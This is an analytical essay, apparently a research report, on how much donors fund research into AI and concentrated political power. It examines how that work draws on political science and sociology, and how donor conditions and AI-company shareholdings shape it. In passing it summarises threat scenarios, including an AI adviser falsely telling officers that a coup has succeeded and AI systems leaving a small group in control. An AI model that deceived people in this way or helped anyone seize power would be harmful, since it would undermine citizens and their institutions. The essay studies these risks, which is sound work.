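On November 26, 2026, almost five months after the deadline, Longview's page for the call listed no awards. The likely total is hard to estimate from the published terms, under which one grant in each area could cost from about $1 million to $36 million. A single grant of $2 million a year for 18 months would be nearly twice what the six groups received from Tallinn's 2025 round.

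### Coefficient Giving and the newer donors

The biggest gap in the figures is Coefficient Giving, because it is the largest donor. Its earlier call on AI governance did not include political economy among its six areas. In *Project Tailwind*, a more recent call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, Coefficient Giving promises founders "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Research on power could fit that description, but the call is still labelled AI safety.

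Coefficient helped create the field by paying Davidson's and Finnveden's salaries during most of their research for the coups report, which no list of grants would show. If it also made a grant on power a tenth the size of Redwood's, that would raise the higher total by 60 percent.

Forethought's finances are also mostly not public. The $103,000 from Tallinn would barely pay one researcher for a year, and three wrote the coups report, so most of Forethought's money must come from elsewhere. Until February 1, 2026, Forethought also offered newcomers contracts and seed funding, and adding these to the grants it received would risk counting the same money twice.

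A new funding call in 2026 shows how much the total depends on what counts as research on power. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million from the foundation and Macroscopic Ventures for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on October 23, and final decisions could take until mid-December.

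Astralis deals with the balance of power between countries, whereas the main arguments about gradual disempowerment and labor leverage concern the balance between people and the institutions that govern or employ them. A middle power could gain influence over AI while its citizens lost influence over their government. But Longview counts the spread of data centers across democracies as part of its subject, and by that standard some of the Astralis money belongs in the total. Including all the Astralis money would raise the higher total from about $6 million to $16 million.

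Much larger sums may follow. In September 2026 Stan wrote that the next wave of AI safety money depended on AI companies selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) lists the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies among the sources of money for AI safety.

This money could also disappear. Chen asked how likely it is that the leading companies will lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person replied that Claude had estimated 10 percent, and that they thought the real figure was higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes also depend heavily on AI, so a crash could hurt both the old donors and the new ones.

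If new donors gave $100 million and divided it in the same proportions as Tallinn's 2025 round, the six groups or others like them would receive about $4.8 million. That would nearly double the published total for 2024 and 2025, even if donors did not shift their priorities toward political economy.

### A few dozen people

In December 2025, Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" who were working to reduce the risk of extreme power concentration. Fewer worked on it full time. The 80,000 Hours page gave the same estimate in September 2026, but the count may not have been updated, so the field could have grown since.

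The estimate also leaves out the many academics, officials and activists who work on concentrated power without focusing on AI. It may also leave out researchers at ACS Research who study how all humans might lose influence, because Hadshar covers only cases where a small group of humans ends up in control and mentions gradual disempowerment as a separate danger. In the post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar described the profile as an interim overview and not a consensus view.

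A rough calculation suggests that the published grants cannot support even this small group. If each of 40 people costs $150,000 a year in salary and other expenses, employing them all full time would take $6 million a year. The grants announced for 2024 and 2025 total $1 million to $3 million a year, enough for 7 to 20 people, and some of that money went to journalists and programmers. Many of the 40 must work on the subject part time, or someone else must be paying them.

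Hadshar's account supports the second explanation. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public round of grants on AI-enabled power concentration, a $4 million program, but said that more money was available privately. The amount matches the Future of Life Institute's call. She evidently did not count the Freedom Track, although the fund had asked the track to consider how to avoid concentrations of authority. This is another reason not to count the whole track as spending on work about power.

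### Money missing from the lists

Almost all of Tallinn's grants are for general support, which recipients can spend on any of their work. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Liam Patell modeled competition between states, received $756,000 in the 2025 round. The AI Futures Project received $2.04 million, more than the six groups combined. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario with two endings, one of which leaves a small committee in control of the most powerful AI. Both groups have done relevant work, but outsiders can't tell what share of their budgets paid for it.

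Organizations other than the six received $32.7 million in the 2025 round. If they spent 5 percent of it on research about political power, that would add $1.6 million to the higher estimate for that round, doubling it.

Including general support can also make the count too high. ACS Research studies AI systems as well as society, so some of its $706,000 probably paid for technical work. If half did, the narrowest count for 2025 would fall from $809,000 to $456,000, or 1.3 percent of the round.

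Donors also make grants outside their public calls. Longview's clients, for example, pay recipients directly, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has an Initiative Committee that chooses grants without accepting applications. In 2024 the fund recommended $522,000 for Longview itself, more than the six groups received that year. The grant was labeled general support, so it is unclear whether any of it helped Longview prepare its work on power concentration.

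Universities and AI companies also pay for some of the research, and donors' lists of grants would not include that spending. David Duvenaud, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment* and organize the workshops that followed, is a professor at the University of Toronto. Two Anthropic employees led the study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which required access to private data, staff time and computing power.

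## How far the work draws on political science and sociology

Research on AI and political power borrows heavily from political science and hardly at all from sociology. Most of it also depends on a premise from economics that AI could replace people in nearly all work. Three texts from 2025 show this pattern: Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, Drago and Laine's essays on the intelligence curse, and Forethought's report on coups.

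### Who wrote the three texts

None of the eleven people who wrote these texts lists an economics, political science or sociology department as an affiliation. Kulveit, who trained as a physicist, lists ACS Research and Charles University in Prague. David Krueger and David Duvenaud are professors of machine learning. Their co-authors list a British government research agency, two small AI organizations and a forecasting website. Davidson, the lead author on coups, studied physics and philosophy.

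Authors' affiliations are a rough guide to what they know. Nora Ammann, another of Kulveit's co-authors, has a background partly in political theory. Authors can also ask for help. Drago and Laine thank five people for reviewing their economics and political economy, and four others for conversations about political theory and institutions. One of the four, Iason Gabriel, is a political philosopher at Google DeepMind. They also thank Duvenaud and Liam Patell, who were working on the same questions, so at least some of the advice came from inside the field.

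### What they cite

The table sorts each reference by its main subject, regardless of its author's degree. Economics includes business, and political science includes international relations, public administration and all research on coups. Writing about AI and its dangers counts as computer science, even if a philosopher wrote it. "Other" includes history, law, media studies, evolutionary theory and studies of whistleblowing.

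| Field | Kulveit and colleagues | Forethought | Drago and Laine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Political science | 13 | 23 | 7 |
| Sociology | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Computer science and AI | 22 | 76 | Not counted |
| Other | 17 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 70 | 121 | 21 |

Drago and Laine's column is not fully comparable with the others because their essays have no reference list and cite mostly through links, many to news stories and blogs. The count therefore covers only books and papers that the essays identify by author or title and that deal with subjects other than AI technology.

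Political science has as many entries as economics in the first text and almost three times as many in the second. Economics has more entries only in the essays, and its lead there is narrow. Sociology has 5 of the 212 entries. The coups report lists no sociology, but it does list seven works that its own authors wrote or co-wrote.

Some entries could be counted under another discipline. Charles Tilly was a sociologist whom political scientists read just as much, and Allan Dafoe, whose article on technological determinism counts here as sociology, is a political scientist. If both entries were counted as political science, Kulveit and colleagues would cite only one work of sociology. If instead two works on digital media, one on Indigenous people in cities and two on frontline officials were added to sociology, they would cite eight. Even then, sociology would have fewer entries than economics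 or political science.

The count also gives every work equal weight. One of the nine economics entries in the essays appeared in a journal for undergraduates, and another is by three economists who later won the Nobel Prize.

### Which citations support the argument

Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Constitution of Society* (1984), by the sociologist Anthony Giddens, once, to support the statement that people influence governments and economies, which in turn shape people's future. Few readers would ask for proof of that, so removing the citation would not weaken the argument.

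Another idea in the same book would have been more useful. Giddens used the term "dialectic of control" for the influence that subordinates usually have over those who depend on them. A prison governor who wants a quiet prison needs the inmates' cooperation, so even inmates can bargain. Implicit alignment is much the same idea applied to whole institutions. Giddens also argued that someone who can no longer make any difference has stopped being an agent, which is close to what the paper means by disempowerment. The paper could have drawn on decades of debate among sociologists about when subordinates have such influence.

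Kulveit and colleagues rely much more on Korinek and Stiglitz's 2018 work on AI and income distribution, which they cite five times. It supports their claim that AI differs from looms and calculators because it could replace people across nearly all mental work. It also describes the extreme case in which competition from AI makes necessities unaffordable and leaves people too weak to defend their property. The work provides much of the support for the paper's claim that useful AI could leave people without an income, but it is largely theoretical, so it shows only what could happen.

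The paper's discussion of the state depends just as much on political science and historical sociology, but it sometimes simplifies them. It cites Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) for the claim that governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. In Tilly's history, this reliance did not always make rulers responsive. Where trade had made cities rich, rulers bargained with merchants for money, but in Russia they relied on landlords to extract men and supplies from serfs, who were in no position to bargain.

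A footnote in Drago and Laine's essays cites the sociologist Miguel Centeno, who found that wars in nineteenth-century Latin America seldom produced strong states that taxed their citizens, partly because governments could borrow or tax trade instead. Centeno's findings limit how widely Tilly's account applies, but neither text discusses the disagreement. The findings matter for AI because they suggest that a government's need for people leads to accountability only under certain conditions.

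The clearest mismatch between this work and the political science it cites concerns schools. Kulveit and colleagues describe public education as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But Paglayan argues that governments often built primary schools after civil wars and other mass violence because elites wanted to teach obedience. If she is right, a government might keep its schools open even when educated workers no longer generated tax revenue, or close them if AI surveillance and propaganda kept order more cheaply. The simplest version of the intelligence curse, which explains such decisions by the return on workers' skills alone, would then be incomplete.

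The paper supports its point about officials' judgment by citing Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a classic study of teachers, police officers and welfare workers. Lipsky also showed how overworked officials ration their help and favor some clients over others. Replacing them with AI could therefore remove some prejudice as well as some mercy, and the balance between the two might differ between a welfare office and an army.

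### How the coups report uses research on coups

Forethought's report puts much of its political science in footnotes, but some of it is essential. In one scenario, an AI adviser tells every officer that a coup has already succeeded. Singh's finding that coups succeed by appearing inevitable is the scenario's only basis for predicting how soldiers would behave.

The report cites Taeko Hiroi and Sawa Omori's finding that coups are more frequent in partly democratic countries, and combines it with the intelligence curse. If governments stop needing their citizens' taxes, democracies may become less accountable and start to resemble those countries. This inference does draw on political science, but each step needs its own evidence. A rich democracy that became less accountable might still differ from the countries Hiroi and Omori studied.

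The report takes its examples of very small coups from Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), but the book's main subject, counterbalancing, is more relevant to the report's proposals. Rulers who counterbalance set up presidential guards or police forces that can resist the regular army. De Bruin found that coups against such rulers were less likely to succeed, but that creating a new armed force could provoke officers into attempting one.

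The report's plan to divide military AI among several commanders and suppliers resembles counterbalancing, so De Bruin's warning may apply to it. A general who learns that someone else will command the new military robots has a reason to attempt a coup before they arrive. A country would face less of this risk if it divided control before anyone had much military AI.

Drago and Laine also borrow the term "infrastructural power" from a 1984 article by the sociologist Michael Mann, who used it for a state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions. They expect AI to increase this power so much that rulers could detect almost any revolt. They use only this half of Mann's distinction. The other half is despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone. Modern democracies have a great deal of infrastructural power and little despotic power, so a state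 that can find every tax evader is not necessarily a dictatorship. The essays still need an argument that AI would free rulers from having to negotiate, and their claims about workers losing leverage come closest to providing it.

Drago and Laine also draw on history, relying on Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler* to support their doubt that governments will choose to share the wealth from AI. Scheidel argues that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics. Income inequality fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without any of these, though far less than it did in rich countries during the world wars. Scheidel's history therefore gives more reason to doubt a drastic redistribution than a modest one.

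### Whom the donors invite

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call listed ten kinds of people who might apply for money to move into the field. Professors could come from "law, political science, economics, computer science, or a related field", and the entry for postdoctoral researchers gives the same four disciplines as examples. Economists and political economists also have their own entry, as do legal scholars, former national security officials and investigative journalists, but the list does not mention sociologists.

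Longview's call does not name sociology, although a sociologist could have applied from "a related field" and Longview said it hoped to attract many disciplines. The omission does not show that Longview would have rejected sociologists, but it suggests that Longview mainly had other applicants in mind. The call names legal analysis, institutional economics and political philosophy as possible approaches to foundational research.

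The call's description of the danger has a similar gap. It says that governments face limits because individuals can object, resign or expose wrongdoing, and that citizens can rebel, but it does not mention unions or strikes. A program focused mainly on individual refusal could miss the collective refusal on which most labor leverage depends.

When Forethought offered support to newcomers, it listed seven examples of useful expertise. They included national security, "democratic backsliding and resilience" and antitrust, but most of the others were technical, such as information security and AI auditing.

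Kulveit and colleagues call for the broadest range of disciplines, writing that understanding gradual disempowerment will probably require economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory. Judging by their references, much of that work remains to be done.

Longview's first grants would be stronger evidence than the invitation in its call, whether they went to two sociologists or to nobody outside law, computer science and economics.

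The donors have a longer record of paying for economic forecasts of advanced AI. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $6.9 million to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and models its economic effects. That grant alone exceeded the highest estimate of what the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn together announced for work on AI and political power in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose, because Epoch spends much of its money on data about chips and AI models. But its economic work has shaped the newer field. Drago and Laine, for example, took Matthew Barnett's forecast of collapsing wages from an Epoch article.

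### What political scientists and sociologists have said

Few political scientists or sociologists have publicly tested or answered the three texts. The strongest connection with academic political science is an earlier article, *Anarchy as Architect* by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, published in 2024 in *International Studies Quarterly*, a leading journal. Kulveit and colleagues rely on it, as do Drago and Laine.

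An invented example shows how its model of competition between states works. Each form of society has a score for welfare and a score for competitiveness, and a society survives only if its competitiveness score is within 1 point of the highest.

| Form of society | Welfare | Competitiveness | Before the new technology | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | Fails | Fails |
| B | 7 | 6 | Survives | Fails |
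| C | 3 | 5 | Survives | Fails |
| D, newly possible | 10 | 6 | Does not exist | Fails |
| E, newly possible | 4 | 9 | Does not exist | Survives |

Before the new technology, people can live in society B, with a welfare score of 7. The technology makes an even better society possible, with a score of 10, but it also makes society E possible. E is so competitive that no other society survives, and welfare falls to 4. So a technology can make people worse off even if it makes a better society possible than any before it.

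Much depends on how severe the consequences are for less competitive states. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states have rarely disappeared through conquest since 1945, and many weak states have lasted for decades. In the example, if societies could survive within 3 points of the leader, both B and D would survive alongside E, and people could have a welfare score of 10. But competition can work without conquest. A government that sees a rival growing faster may copy its methods, or voters may replace leaders who fall behind. Political scientists are well placed to study whether AI would make this pressure stronger than it has been since 1945.

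The article is weaker evidence that outsiders have taken up the subject, because Garfinkel and Dafoe both helped build the field of AI governance, with support from some of the same donors. It does show that this kind of argument can pass peer review in political science.

Scholars of public administration have also begun to contribute. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which people stay free only as long as the state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. The state might use it to watch and control everyone, or private groups with powerful AI might leave the state too weak to govern.

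Drago and Laine cite this work for the first danger, the "Despotic Leviathan". Their remedies risk the second, because spreading powerful AI widely would help prevent despotism but could also weaken the state that collects taxes, pays benefits and enforces property rights. They do address this danger by proposing stronger institutions and defenses against attacks. With the corridor, they could ask how much diffusion is too much, which their essays leave open.

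In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans posed a broader challenge by arguing that large AI models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies, and not as intelligent agents. These earlier inventions also process more information than any one person could, and they changed who held power without replacing people altogether.

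Their article casts doubt on a premise the three texts share, though it is not a response to them. If AI resembles a bureaucracy, the main question is whom it serves and who can contest its decisions, not when it will make people unnecessary. AI systems have since become able to do much longer tasks on their own, which makes the comparison with writing or markets less convincing. The comparison with bureaucracies remains more convincing because bureaucracies also act, and their members have spent centuries learning how to control them.

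### What economic models do well

Gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse both begin with claims about wages, ownership and tax revenue. Economists have long studied these subjects, and their models require them to state their assumptions exactly. Readers can then change an assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds.

Drago and Laine, for example, reproduce a graph from a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In a note below the graph, they mention another scenario from the same work, in which the share of tasks that AI cannot do falls sharply but then levels off, and wages drop before they recover. Whether people end up poor therefore depends heavily on whether there is still some work that AI cannot do. An essay that said only that AI would "devalue labor" could leave that assumption unstated.

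Numbers also help people decide what to do first. A government that expects labor's share of income to fall from 60 percent to 55 could adjust its tax rates, but one that expects a fall to 5 percent would need a different tax system. An account of how workers lose status might describe both cases equally well and give the finance ministry little idea which to prepare for.

Economists can also model a world that has never existed, whereas historical sociologists can study only societies that needed people's work.

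### What they tend to leave out

A model of wages does not explain whether people would organize when their wages fell, but sociologists have explicit models of collective action. In 1978 Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once enough others have started. The first person needs nobody else, the second needs one other rioter, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs 99. The first breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting.

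If the second person will join only after two others have rioted, instead of one, the riot ends with a single broken window instead of spreading, even though the crowd's average anger has hardly changed. In the same model, AI surveillance could have a large effect even if it reached few people, because a government that could identify and deter the first few protesters might never have to face the rest. But a union or church that brought out 20 people at once could restart the protest, so the survival of such organizations might matter more than average income.

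In a footnote, Drago and Laine suggest that a new political movement might win a redistribution of wealth because people without jobs could spend all their time on politics. This is an exception to their argument, but they do not discuss who would organize these people once they no longer met at work.

Their essays also treat states and companies as "powerful actors" that respond to incentives, but groups within a ministry can have conflicting interests. If AI replaced 5,000 clerks, the finance department would save money, but the clerks' managers might lose much of their budget and status, and could delay the change for years. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organizations also copy one another to look respectable, even when this does not make them more efficient.

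Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to hand over decisions to AI because firms that are slower to do so lose business. If DiMaggio and Powell are right, many firms would instead do so because prestigious firms had done it first, and hospitals and ministries with no direct competitors would follow. Rules that keep people in charge could spread in the same way if respected organizations adopted them early. Researchers could check whether organizations adopt AI after losing business to a rival or after a prestigious peer adopts it.

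Legitimacy is also missing from most models of revenue. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), which Kulveit and colleagues cite, the political scientist Margaret Levi argued that people pay taxes more willingly when they trust the government to keep its promises and expect others to pay too. A government of AI officials might be efficient and honest but still lose that trust if people thought it had no right to rule them. The loss of trust would matter less if AI could collect every tax by force, so it would restrain governments most in the early years, while they still needed cooperation.

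"Humans" and "regular people" are broad categories. Drago and Laine say that AI may replace most office workers several years before robots can replace plumbers and builders. Wages might then become more equal, which would lower measured income inequality. But they add that this could destabilize society if Peter Turchin is right that unrest grows when a country has more would-be members of the elite than elite positions. Laid-off lawyers and managers often have savings, contacts and experience of running organizations. They might lead a movement that also defends poorer workers, or demand protection only for their own professions.

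## What donors' conditions and investments do to the research

Suppose a sociologist wants to spend three years with a dockworkers' union at a port that is bringing in automated cranes. She would attend meetings, interview members and managers, and watch how the union decides whether to strike. Her direct costs would be $300,000, and the main result would be a book in the fourth year. A study like this could show how workers lose the power to shut down the port while they still have jobs there.

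### How the proposal would fare

Longview Philanthropy wanted work on a specific way that AI could concentrate power, or on a defense against it. It excluded research on "existing inequalities", which would probably rule out a sociologist's study of how automated cranes affect dockworkers' pay. But it accepted defenses that are not specific to AI, since many checks and balances work generally. The sociologist could therefore ask how much automation it takes before a strike no longer restrains a port's owners. That would improve her chance of funding, but she would have changed her question before starting the research.

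The timetable is a bigger problem. Longview wanted useful results "in months rather than years". It was open to long projects, but a typical first grant of 18 months would cover only half of the ethnographer's fieldwork, and a renewal would depend on evidence of success. She may spend much of the first year persuading people to talk to her. She could publish early figures on how much cargo moves during a stoppage, but she might lose the trust of one side or both if she reported on a dispute still in progress.

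Longview also told applicants not to "fixate" on what AI could do in mid-2026. The sociologist can observe only the machines the port already has. She could explain which of her findings would still hold if the port needed no dockworkers, but an economist could meet this condition much more easily by changing a number in a model.

The Future of Life Institute accepted projects of up to three years, which suits her better. However, it discouraged proposals that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms", and unions are one of the oldest of these. A study of ordinary strikes would therefore look weaker than a study of a union that demands access to its employer's AI records. The rule left some room for older remedies. One of the thirteen awards funded work on antitrust law, though on a new question about national security.

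The conditions affect other kinds of research too.

| Condition | Work it favors | Work it makes harder to fund |
|---|---|---|
| A specific link to extreme concentration (Longview) | Rules on who may command robot soldiers | Studies of present wage gaps |
| Results in months (Longview) | Tracking of governments' dealings with AI companies | Archival history and long fieldwork |
| Attention to much stronger AI (Longview) | Economic models and scenarios | Observation of AI already in use |
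| New approaches to problems caused by AI (Future of Life Institute) | AI assistants loyal to individual users | Evaluations of existing labor law |
| No dismissal of rapid AI progress (Future of Life Institute) | Forecasts of when power could become permanent | Arguments that AI is mostly hype |

The last condition makes agreement among grantees less informative. If 40 of 100 qualified researchers expect AI to surpass human experts soon, and the other 60 are rejected or never apply, every funded paper will start from the same forecast. Progress since 2024 has supported that forecast, but similar selection could leave weaker claims unchallenged, such as the claim that nobody could remove a regime built on AI.

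Both donors also limit overhead, the money a university charges for buildings, libraries and administration. On direct costs of $300,000, Longview's 10 percent cap would allow $30,000, and the Future of Life Institute's 15 percent cap would allow $45,000. At 50 percent, close to the rate many American research universities charge the federal government, overhead would be $150,000. Universities often accept less from charities, so the caps would rarely stop a project. But Longview's cap applied only to universities and community colleges. With other applicants, Longview was "usually not at all concerned" about the share of a budget spent on running costs. An independent institute could therefore include its full rent, which gives it a small advantage over a sociology department.

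### Urgency, neglect and charity law

If Longview is right that hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years, a book published in the fourth year might come too late. This is a serious concern for any slow method, however good.

Yet the donors' own grantees depend on slow research. Forethought's report on coups, for example, relies on Singh's hundreds of hours of interviews. Donors with limited money can reasonably leave such work to universities and use the results. But the ethnography is urgent too, because once the cranes have replaced the dockworkers, nobody can observe how the union made its decisions.

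Donors also prefer problems that others neglect. Alexander Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this is partly why Coefficient Giving does not spend more on American democracy. This preference makes sense for each dollar considered alone, but it can steer money away from the established fields whose researchers know most about how citizens hold on to power.

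The ban on electoral work exists because Longview operates under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which forbids charities from supporting or opposing candidates. The sociologist could record how the union chooses which candidates to endorse, but the grant could not pay her to help it choose. Neither the law nor the call forbids research on divisive subjects, though a cautious applicant might avoid asking which party had done more to weaken unions.

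For-profit applicants faced further terms because a charity's money must not enrich private owners. They had to publish their results free of charge before using them commercially, and Longview could demand repayment if they did not.

### Separate reviewers for freedom and fairness

The sociologist might do better with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which since 2024 has had separate reviewers for two values, freedom and fairness. According to the fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* (2026), some values have become associated with the political left or right, so a panel looking for consensus may neglect them even if everyone would benefit. The fund calls a society free when people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances".

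The definition of freedom resembles what philosophers call non-domination. It fits the port well because owners who can replace a crew without consulting anyone have arbitrary power over that crew, even if they never use that power. The sociologist could also argue from fairness, since the fund worries that people with advantages will use AI to secure their position.

The S-Process already favors applicants whom even one recommender strongly supports, and separate tracks guarantee that each value is the starting point for some recommenders. The tracks also changed who got money in the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

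Donors have widened the range of values more than the range of assumptions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses the recommenders and defines the values. It introduces both by citing experts who consider AI an extinction-level threat, and describes serving those values as a "stepping-stone" to reducing future risks to humanity. A recommender who did not believe in that threat could still favor the ethnography, but would be working within a program built on the belief that the threat is real.

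### Shares in the companies under study

Some of these donors have owned stakes in the companies whose power their grantees study. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to *Neuron Makers*. How much of the company he still owns is unclear.

Dustin Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that he and Cari Tuna had moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not personally profit from selling it. The report, which Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, values the stake in the billions. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

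The transfer removes a personal motive, but Coefficient may have an institutional one, because a rise in Anthropic's share price would enlarge its budget if the nonprofit pays for its grants. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the couple's foundation had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024, before the transfer. Private foundations must list their investments in their public tax returns, so a later return could show whether Good Ventures received the shares. Other kinds of nonprofit generally don't have to publish their investments.

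The other two donors are harder to assess. Longview mostly directs its clients' money, so its financial exposure depends on what those clients own. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded the AI company xAI, but Buterin later gave the institute far more.

Critics suspect that these ties affect who gets grants. Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt AI development, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Donors turn down most applicants, for many reasons, so a rejection alone can't establish the motive.

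There is also evidence against the simplest version of the charge. Tallinn has helped fund MIRI's campaign to stop companies like Anthropic from building their most ambitious systems. Open Philanthropy employed two of the people who wrote that the head of an AI company might stage a coup. Moskovitz said that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing".

Longview asked for ways to secure AI without nationalizing it. An investor would dislike nationalization because it threatens his shares, and a person who fears dictatorship would dislike it because it gives one government too much power, so it would be hard to tell from this request whether investments had influenced it. Longview also asked for new taxes and redistribution, which could cost AI shareholders a great deal, so its requests as a whole do not look like an investor's.

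### What Anthropic's flotation changes

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The company will match their donations with further shares.

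Donors can take a long time to turn pledges into grants. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

Anthropic is becoming a donor too. It announced in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that 5 percent of its shares would go to a new fund if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the company's debut value of $1.5 trillion. The board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

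Anthropic said the fund might address, for example, the effect of AI on workers. It had already committed $200 million to studying and responding to this problem. That is more than 30 times the higher estimate of what the AI safety donors announced for research on AI and political power in 2024 and 2025, though the comparison is loose because some of the $200 million may go to help workers directly. Still, a company whose products may replace dockworkers could provide much more money for studying them than any of the older donors. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said that governments should do their own research on AI's harms and benefits rather than leave it to the companies.

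Even money from independent donors may rise and fall with the value of AI companies. The technology news site TNW argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". A watchdog whose budget grows with a company's share price may hesitate to recommend anything that would lower that price.

One respectable argument for holding such shares is what the economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls mission hedging. Suppose AI is equally likely to boom or stall, and each dollar granted does one unit of good in a stall and three in a boom, when the danger is greater. AI shares would be worth $180 in a boom and $20 in a stall, while bonds would be worth $100 either way. Both are worth $100 on average, but the shares would do an average of 280 units of good and the bonds 200. The calculation assumes that owning the shares does not affect the donor's judgment,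 which critics doubt. It also leaves out the grantees who would lose their jobs if AI stalled.

### Who discloses what

When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, and that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Readers could therefore consider these relationships when judging the grant. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board that year and stayed until 2021. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, had gone to work there.

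Other disclosures stay inside the organization. Longview's American arm requires directors to report conflicts on a form, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq. In its 2026 call, Longview asked applicants to identify the risks of their own projects but did not state whether the donors funding the grants owned AI shares. The Future of Life Institute may pay grants through a donor-advised fund, which is an account at another charity. That charity is then formally the grantmaker.

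Anthropic's stock market listing will not reveal much more about donors' stakes. American rules require anyone who owns more than 5 percent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stake. Five percent of Anthropic is worth tens of billions of dollars, so a nonprofit could hold several billion dollars' worth of shares without disclosing them under that rule.

Recipients have different policies on money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer's reporting on donors' influence is itself partly funded by those donors. It discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, and after publication it added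 that Longview had donated to its publisher.

### Depending on one or two funders

Critics of Coefficient usually complain about its size. If an organization gets most of its budget from a donor no one else could replace, one program officer with doubts can force it to close. Its staff may start to choose projects by guessing what that officer wants. The field then neglects whatever the donor overlooks, even if no one censors any research.

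Coefficient accepts part of this. In an October 2025 post, it acknowledged its "concentrated share" of AI safety funding and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Berger told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient to dominate the coming wave of giving. Those answers will be more convincing if new donors make their own decisions rather than simply handing Coefficient their money.

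Having more donors would also create a risk, because a harmful project needs only one of them to fund it. Suppose each donor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly funding a guide that would help coup plotters, and a 30 percent chance of funding a good but unusual project such as the ethnography.

| Number of independent donors | Chance the guide gets money | Chance the ethnography gets money |
|---|---|---|
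| 1 | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 83 percent |

Donors can reduce the first risk by warning one another about dangerous projects while making their other decisions separately. But having more donors helps much less if they share advisers, friends and forecasts. Five donors who always agreed would give the ethnography the same 30 percent chance of funding as one donor would.

Anthropic's wealth could therefore add many donors without making the field much more independent. The new donors would hold shares in the same company, and many would know the same people. Grantees remember the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which left charities without promised grants and facing demands to return money. Gifts from legitimately earned shares should not bring such demands, even if the share price later collapses.

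Berger also defends philanthropy's freedom to fund ideas that have neither majority support nor a market. That is a good argument for funding shrimp welfare or early work on AI risk, but a weaker one for funding research on how citizens should share power, because those citizens have a claim to help choose the research questions.

### The Ford Foundation and behavioral science

The Ford Foundation had a comparable chance to shape a field after the Second World War. From 1951 to 1957 its Behavioral Sciences Program, under Bernard Berelson, spent more than $20 million on research into how people act, favoring surveys, experiments and statistics. The label "behavioral sciences" was unfamiliar then, and some of its early supporters had preferred it to "social science" partly because politicians might confuse the latter with socialism.

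Ford's money helped shift political science from describing constitutions to measuring how people voted and formed opinions. Robert Dahl, a leader of this movement, wrote in 1961 that it would have struggled if the big foundations had opposed it. He also credited better survey methods, scholars' wartime experience and refugees from Europe, so Ford sped up the change but did not start it.

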